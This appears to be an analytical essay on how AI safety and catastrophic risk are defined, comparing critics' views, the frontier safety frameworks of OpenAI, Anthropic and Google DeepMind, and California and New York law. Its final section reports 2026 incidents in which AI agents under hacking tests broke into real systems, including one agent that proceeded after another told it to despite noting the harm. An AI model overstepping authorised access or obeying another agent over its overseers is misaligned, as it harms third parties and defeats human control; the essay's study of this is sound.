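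Newer evidence supports the critics' point that the tools of safety research are general. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. The study deliberately defined safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment and loss of control. Even so, 72% of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were mainly about control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. A paper's subject is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm it addresses. The figures don't show that researchers neglect catastrophe, since someone may study a model's internals in order to detect deception.

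For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine research communities with different conceptions. One chooses projects by how much they would reduce harm from AI, and another by how much they would reduce catastrophic harm from future systems. The second community automatically gives low priority to present harms and to people who know about them. It also accepts research on present models only if someone argues that the results will carry over to future ones, so if two teams ran the same experiments, only a team that made this argument would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could talk about safety in the distant future while resisting effective rules.

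They consider the worry that their own community would neglect catastrophes, and answer that it would prioritize them whenever that was the best way to reduce harm. They suspect it usually won't be the best way, but that is a judgement about the risks, which a definition can't settle.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it stipulates that the first community chooses projects on their merits, so a community with any extra restriction is bound to look worse. Real funders can't reliably compare the benefits of fixing a hiring tool with those of preventing an engineered pandemic. They may favour whatever is easiest to measure, in which case a separate field could protect work whose results will take decades to show. The complaint about the two teams also applies to the Safety Conception, because it classifies research by its aim. If one team ran an experiment out of curiosity and another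 ran the same experiment to prevent harm, only the second would count as doing AI safety.

The critics' practical advice is harder to dismiss. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want researchers who study deceptive AI to learn from those who study misinformation. They also think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. DeepMind's separate councils for AGI safety and wider responsibility look like the sort of arrangement they oppose, even if the two work closely together.

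### Catastrophe by accumulation

The discussion so far has been about whether one field should study both present harms and catastrophes, on the assumption that they are different things. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could become a catastrophe. The usual stories of AI catastrophe describe what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system pursues a goal that people didn't intend, gains control of factories, power and computers, and causes a sudden disaster. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

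Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. AI first causes a local disturbance, such as a flood of fake news reports or the loss of many jobs in one industry. The effects spread to politics, markets and the armed forces, and some of them reinforce themselves. For example, a government that watches its citizens more closely may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance. Each disturbance leaves the system less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, a shock that society would once have absorbed can cause it to collapse. She compares this with climate change, which results from the accumulation of emissions that each matter little.

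Her example is set in 2040. By then, AI systems have flooded public debate with fabrications, made household devices easy to hack and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information begin to riot. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

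DeepMind's definition of severe harm covers "incidents" that are consequential enough. The attack in Kasirzadeh's example would clearly qualify, since a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Her theory is a greater challenge to DeepMind than the example is, because in the theory the final shock can be modest.

Suppose instead that years of AI-written scams and fake videos have destroyed a country's trust in its banks and government, and a hacker then shuts down its payment system for three days. A healthy country would recover, but this one collapses. In hindsight, people could call the attack a severe incident because its consequences were enormous. But a developer has to assess the danger beforehand, and it might well have judged that a model able to help with a three-day outage posed no severe danger. It would have excluded the scams and videos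 too, since each was small and such things happened every day. The definition would thus include the catastrophe only after it had happened. A society that declined without any final shock would be even harder to fit under the definition, because there would be no incident to name. DeepMind recognizes this kind of danger, but classes it as a structural risk and leaves it to new norms and institutions.

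Kasirzadeh has shown that accumulation is a coherent possibility, but not how likely it is. She sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden catastrophe, and wants computer simulations to explore it further. Some object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues in reply that today's world is much more connected, and cites the global spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that they are irreversible, since most of the systems it disrupted recovered.

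Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her example uses those that could affect whole systems. A biased hiring tool might contribute to a collapse through inequality and distrust, but people who object to it mostly do so because it is unfair. If its small contribution to a collapse were the only reason to fix it, it would probably remain a low priority.

### What 383 papers cover

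In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research on making AI safe. In their view, tying AI safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, give the public a false idea of the field, and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general.

They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, partly to catch work that had not gone through peer review. The database search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and the citations added 117. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight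 types of risk.

The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Other groups dealt with deliberate attacks, systems that nobody can monitor properly, and robots or other agents that act dangerously while learning. The smallest group was "undesirable behavior", which included agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, as well as the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety work in fields such as aviation, and shouldn't be mainly associated with existential risk.

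The result depends heavily on the search. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that copes well with bad data, so it isn't surprising that noise ranked first. The review also omits the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and only partly covers company research and preprints. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their sample ends in 2023, before much of the current research on AI agents.

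The range of work Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found differs somewhat from the range Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to cover. The review's search terms didn't include "bias", "fairness" or "privacy", although the search still found some papers on privacy. Most of the sample is about making machines reliable, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn against defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude, for example, philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. The review is good evidence that people worked on the safety of AI for many reasons besides catastrophe, but much weaker evidence on whether discrimination belongs to the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also stress that they don't mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

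### If AGI is the wrong goal

Another group objects to the first word in "AGI safety". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six traps:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: researchers make claims so vague that no experiment could refute them.
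- Presuming value-neutrality: they treat a political or ethical choice as a purely technical one.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goals they adopt.
- Generality debt: they call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: affected communities and other disciplines get little say in the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more goals, making them specific, and involving more people in choosing them. They accept that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and credit Morris and colleagues at DeepMind with attempting one. But they doubt that this would be enough, because people attach such strong hopes and fears to "intelligence" and "generality" that interested parties can use either term to ask for more power and resources.

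Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize AGI as a goal, so their argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to AGI safety. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI can still want research on how it might go wrong, since companies are trying to build it. Google also says that its approach doesn't need a strict definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a single shared goal may be necessary for collective action on problems like the climate crisis. Supporters of AGI safety could reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is the same sort of goal.

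Generality debt is the trap that causes the most trouble for safety. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant for everything has no specific conditions to test. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, similarly maintains that nobody can assure safety without considering the intended use, though it defines safety broadly as the absence of harm to people or the environment. A school and a hospital, for instance, would accept different kinds and amounts of harm. A developer can test a general model for a few severe dangers, but those tests won't show whether the model is safe to use on a hospital's wards.

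### The case for a division of labour

The best reply to these objections is DeepMind's argument for precaution, which holds that if a first failure would be too large to learn from, developers need methods that don't rely on failures happening first. On this view, catastrophic risk has a separate programme because it needs different methods, and this doesn't imply that other harms matter less.

Lin and colleagues give an example of why similar-looking problems can need different tools. When Alice sends Bob a message, static on the line may corrupt it. She can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob will notice if the two no longer match. This fails against an intelligent enemy, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. Alice and Bob then need a secret key. Lin and colleagues use the example to separate accidents from attacks, not small harms from large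 ones. It also applies to a model that deceives its overseers, because tests that catch honest mistakes may not catch a model that is trying to pass them.

A narrow scope also makes it easier to do one job thoroughly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), mentions that a model's flattery could amplify bias or cause psychological harm. Some definitions leave out such harms to focus the analysis on specific hazards. Even the Safety Conception would need specialists, since the people who study pathogens can't also audit every hiring tool.

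This is a good answer to the charge that a separate programme ranks some victims above others. It also partly meets Harding and Kirk-Giannini's first test, because work on harms too severe to learn from by letting them happen has something in common besides the size of the harm. But as they point out, the tools overlap a great deal. The biggest difference is how early a developer has to act, and on how much evidence. That may justify separate rules for releasing a model and a team with the authority to enforce them, but it's a much weaker reason for separate conferences or for teams that don't read each other's work.

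The reply doesn't address the danger that smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. A society can't learn from its own irreversible collapse, so by DeepMind's reasoning this danger calls for precaution too. Someone would have to keep track of the total harm even if, as DeepMind could argue, the smaller harms are visible and people can fix them one at a time. Kasirzadeh suggests her own division of labour. Central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, would address sudden catastrophes, while a network of bodies would watch different sectors for accumulating ones and share what they found. She wants to connect the two kinds of work, which doesn't require merging them.

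The division of labour also assumes that people will fix the harms they observe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. They say the problem persisted more than eight years after the press reported it in 2015. In excluding regular harms, DeepMind seems to assume that society can cope with them, but a harm can also be regular because the people who could stop it have little reason to, particularly if it affects a group with little power.

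Silva goes further, arguing that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Only three of the 254 papers on race in the study described the racial harm in the language of safety. This shows how researchers label such harms but not why, and DeepMind's stated reason for its boundary has nothing to do with race. Still, a developer that leaves familiar harms to ordinary methods relies on those methods working. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's demand that researchers judge each project by the harm it would prevent is hard to rebut where those methods have failed for years.

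## Which risks developers' safety frameworks count as catastrophic

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. A framework therefore has to be more definite than a developer's general statements about which risks belong in its programme for severe harm. Of the three, only OpenAI defines a catastrophe with numbers, and its thresholds are far higher than those California and New York have since written into law.

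### How large the harm must be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version whose key term is "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

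OpenAI kept the sum of money the same but changed "many" to "thousands", so a disaster that kills a few hundred people is now clearly below the threshold. It set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

OpenAI is rewriting the 2025 version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company announced this in August 2026, after one unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and another, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. No replacement seems to have appeared yet.

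Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" to refer generally to the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning. A footnote explains that the new kinds of chemical and biological weapons mentioned in the policy are ones that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

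Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe risks" and doesn't set a numerical threshold for severity either. This is consistent with the company's view that society should decide where severe harm begins.

### The capabilities on each list

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI currently tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). It studies some others as "Research Categories", including autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running.

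Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to design new weapons instead of recruiting one of the few people, perhaps some hundreds worldwide, who can do so.

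The third threshold, for misalignment, depends on how people use AI systems as well as on what the systems can do. It applies once people rely heavily on systems that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so that sabotage by these systems could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

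The last threshold is for automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one, plausibly because of automation. For example, if developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective" scale of their models grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years' growth in one would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough to meet the threshold, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

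Anthropic's safety framework includes fast research, which doesn't kill anyone by itself, because it could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has safeguards ready.

DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Levels for the thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer mitigates it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* divides them into two groups, one for misuse and one for machine-learning research and misalignment. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises. DeepMind added deceptive alignment in February 2025 and manipulation that September.

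| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Tracked, together with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold of its own | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Studied as research categories | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Tracked as misalignment |
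| Manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | No threshold of its own | Tracked since September 2025 |

All three frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons and automated research. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no threshold for cyberattacks, which fits Amodei's view that they are much less likely to kill people than biological weapons are. Anthropic may still assess cyberattacks, because its four thresholds are only the minimum that its regular risk reports must cover. Each report must also explain how the company chose which threats to assess.

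### What reaching a threshold requires

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each tracked capability. A model at the "High" level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. In hacking, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, where the company put a model at that level for the first time.

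Until April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The company can now release a more dangerous model if it judges the safeguards good enough.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. The first version of its policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise that Anthropic will do the latter alone.

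For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic's own plans differ little from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its filters against dangerous answers, its checks on users exempt from them, its rewards for people who find ways around them, and its security controls. It expects these to meet the industry standard. The difference is much larger for automated research. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state, or the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, full logs of its AI development, alignment tests of its models, and reports that an outside expert reviews.

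Anthropic commits to delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if all of them can make strong arguments for the safety of their own most capable models. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Its reason for the conditions is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. That's a serious argument, but the commitment is weakest in a close race with reckless rivals, when the danger would probably be greatest. OpenAI has a milder version of the same condition. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

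For each of its levels, DeepMind describes how to mitigate the risk and recommends how strongly to protect the model against theft. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, says in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal body must approve a documented safety case before DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. DeepMind says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

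Someone has to judge whether a model has reached any of these thresholds. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found it plausible that Anthropic's models were already past that threshold in July, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

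### The lower numbers in the law

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to be open about how they manage catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

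A single incident must cause all the harm, and only some kinds of incident count. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describe three: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from already public information and from lawful activities of the federal government. The government exclusion leaves a gap like the one in DeepMind's idea of misuse, which doesn't cover military uses that a developer has agreed to.

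As enacted in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's term, "catastrophic risk", and California's figures. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

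The amendment roughly halved the number of victims needed for an event to count as a catastrophe, though it made the law more lenient in other respects. For example, it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe than these laws do. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, OpenAI requires about 40 times as many victims as the states do. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, it requires 200 times as much damage. GovAI writes that the developers' frameworks served as a foundation for these laws, so legislators evidently adopted the general idea but set lower thresholds.

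Developers have responded to California's definition of "catastrophic risk" by writing a second document. Anthropic keeps its own definition in the Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses California's in a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

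Having two meanings of "catastrophic risk" could cause trouble for developers. New York forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A company could truthfully say that its model poses little risk of destabilising the world even if the model poses a material risk of helping someone kill 60 people, so it would have to be careful about which of these risks it called catastrophic.

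### Sixty deaths and $400 million

Suppose a few people with no training in chemistry make a poison gas with expert-level help from a frontier model and release it in a railway station. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage comes to $400 million.

| Definition | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | "Many" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear |
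| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No number | No number | Almost certainly not |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No number | No number | Open to argument |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as enacted in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

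The deaths alone are enough to meet the definitions in California's law and New York's amended law, because either threshold is sufficient. Strictly, these laws define a risk, so a foreseeable and material risk of such an attack must have existed beforehand. The attack falls far short of OpenAI's thresholds, since sixty deaths are 3% of 2,000 and $400 million is 0.2% of $200 billion. Under OpenAI's 2023 wording, someone could at least have argued that the attack counted, because sixty people are "many individuals" in ordinary speech. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe are so much larger that the attack would hardly qualify.

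Small changes in the facts can change whether an event legally counts as a catastrophe. Suppose a hacker uses the model to shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients die. This would count in California if the model ran the attack by itself, but probably not if the hacker directed every step, because California's law lists cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight. If 60 people died in separate cases over a year, each after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, the deaths would not count under either law because they would not be a single incident.

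The definitions matter less for the gas attack than they appear to in the table. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, then tests whether a model has them, without waiting for an attack. A model that could teach novices to make poison gas might well reach the High level even if the first group to use it killed only 60 people, because a similar weapon could kill far more. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's lower weapons threshold.

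The difference between the two thresholds matters most for capabilities whose worst plausible result falls between them. If a new capability could cause 300 deaths in one incident but was very unlikely to cause thousands, OpenAI would have no reason to track it under this framework. California might still treat the risk as catastrophic if the incident was of a kind on its list.

### Persuasion comes off one list and goes on another

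The lists also depend on judgements that have little to do with the number of victims. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its capabilities of concern in 2023 but dropped it in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company said it would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations. Experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and greater emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication.

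This explains who would handle persuasion, but not why it no longer belonged on the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical explanation, the criterion that harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". He had earlier attacked Meta for proposing such a criterion. He accepted that people can sometimes cope with a harm by responding after it starts, and that other parts of OpenAI and society at large should handle moderate risks from persuasion. But he thought OpenAI still had to track the severe ones, because the whole point of a preparedness framework is to measure risks long before they become problems.

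The criterion has the same rationale as OpenAI's gradual releases, which is that people can recover from many errors. A voter who believes a false story, for example, can later read a correction. But the worst cases of persuasion are harder to undo. An election result normally stands for years, even if everybody learns about the manipulation the next day, and a government that kept itself in power with personalised propaganda might never allow a correction. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had listed this sort of propaganda among the dangers of misuse. It seems to have judged biological weapons by the worst harm they could do but persuasion by its typical harm.

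Shah and colleagues at DeepMind included persuasion among the severe misuse risks in the same month that OpenAI dropped it. In September 2025, DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts".

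DeepMind said it added manipulation to its framework by building on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* also reports this. A company representative told Axios that DeepMind had developed new tests, some with human participants. This at least suggests that manipulation is measurable, which is another of OpenAI's criteria.

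DeepMind's category is narrower than its name suggests. It covers misuse, so it doesn't obviously include a chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it when nobody intended that. DeepMind also decides which contexts are "high stakes" and how large a change in beliefs counts as substantial. An operation that shifted a national election would presumably qualify, but a salesman who used a model to talk pensioners out of their savings one by one probably wouldn't.

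OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published this framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the areas the framework covers. California's definition doesn't mention manipulation but the European code does, so the code is probably why OpenAI brought it back. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework, which leaves manipulation out, the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so its two documents differ on whether manipulation is one of those risks.

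### Harms on nobody's list

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for bias, loss of privacy or job losses. They also leave out most harms to individual users, including bad medical advice and emotional dependence. The two state laws omit the same harms.

Job losses from AI could be large enough to fall within OpenAI's range for severe harm. If AI put five million people out of work and each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $250 billion a year. Job losses still don't qualify, because they come gradually and governments can compensate people for at least some of the damage. A biased hiring tool doesn't qualify because discrimination isn't new and a single case isn't severe by this standard. These are defensible reasons for leaving a harm out of an emergency plan, but a harm left out for these reasons can still be large in total.

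All three companies acknowledge that other risks matter and refer to other policies for them. Anthropic names its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and its research on AI's effects on society. The latest version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It restricts election interference, deceptive political or commercial campaigns and unauthorised surveillance, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* adds that high-risk uses in health, law and finance now require a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. Anthropic thus handles part of what DeepMind treats as a possible severe risk through its terms of use.

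OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version rests on five values, including honesty, care and minimising harm. Google DeepMind uses its safety framework alongside Google's AI Principles, according to its *Frontier Safety* page.

Under a safety framework, a developer is supposed to hold back a model with a dangerous ability to help build biological weapons until the safeguards are good enough. Usage policies and the Model Spec work differently. A usage policy mainly binds the customer. It can forbid a landlord to spy on his tenants with Claude, but if the model gives worse answers to people who write in Swahili, no customer has broken a rule. The Model Spec applies to the model's own conduct, but OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully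 follow it, and it released them anyway.

Job losses are the hardest risk to classify. A firm that replaces its clerks with AI is using the product as the developer intended, so there is no misuse for a usage policy to forbid, and even a perfectly honest and careful model would replace them. Anthropic's research may show how many people lose their jobs, but neither that research nor any threshold in the three frameworks requires a developer to withhold a model because of job losses.

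## Whether harm by present systems belongs to AGI safety

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for harm to individual users, including death. Yet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI interrupted the training of its newest models and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk, both partly because of incidents that hurt nobody. Developers evidently don't use the amount of harm an event has done so far to decide whether to connect it with catastrophe.

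### What AI agents damaged in 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while the company was testing their hacking skills. The models were running as AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset, entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unharmed.

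OpenAI classified the agents' behaviour as misalignment and called the incident a "warning shot". It now thinks that present models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests, as it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which obtained a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into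 its infrastructure. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that in the third case, an internal research model stopped once it recognised it had reached a real system.

More cases followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found a fourth case in its own records by September. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. There may well be others that nobody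 has found.

### Mistake or misalignment?

Anthropic's first account was milder than OpenAI's. The company said it had found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and that the models had done what the test asked, in most cases while wrongly believing that the environment wasn't real. In a separate assessment of the incidents, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, but only "within a narrow scope", because the models kept trying to solve their exercises throughout.

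Under DeepMind's 2025 definitions, an incident like this is either misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the system knew. DeepMind's AGI safety programme works on misalignment but not mistakes. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so the incident seems at first to be a mistake.

For Mythos 5, however, Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make the situation clearer, the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

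The Hugging Face breach is a clearer case of misalignment. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent told it to. Neither company's incidents were severe by DeepMind's standard, but DeepMind's AGI safety researchers study this kind of behaviour.

### From a small breach to a catastrophe

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development, though he concedes that it hurt nobody and that the economic damage was "minimal". He argues that the breach revealed a bad tendency in agents of limited ability, and that later, more capable agents with the same tendency could do catastrophic damage.

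He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is also the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic has made a more cautious version of the same inference. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the new models' abilities and risks, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company says the incidents made it less certain. That seems proportionate to a few small breaches, but the labels have no numbers attached, so outsiders can't tell how far the estimate moved.

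The inference is reasonable in form, like learning from near misses at nuclear plants, but it holds only if the bad tendency persists as models improve. Some evidence suggests that it need not. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the breach. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while the stronger Astra model never did. OpenAI had trained Astra with the breach in mind, so the result shows that the company could correct a fault it knew about. It is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has discovered, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

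The agents were also working under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Even after such a large reduction, the number of incidents depends on how often a developer runs the system. If one run in ten had gone wrong before, a 100-fold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or a thousand incidents in a million runs.

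Some people close to the subject are less alarmed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says the Hugging Face breach is more about containment than about an attacker, and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Some agents refused to take part in the attack.

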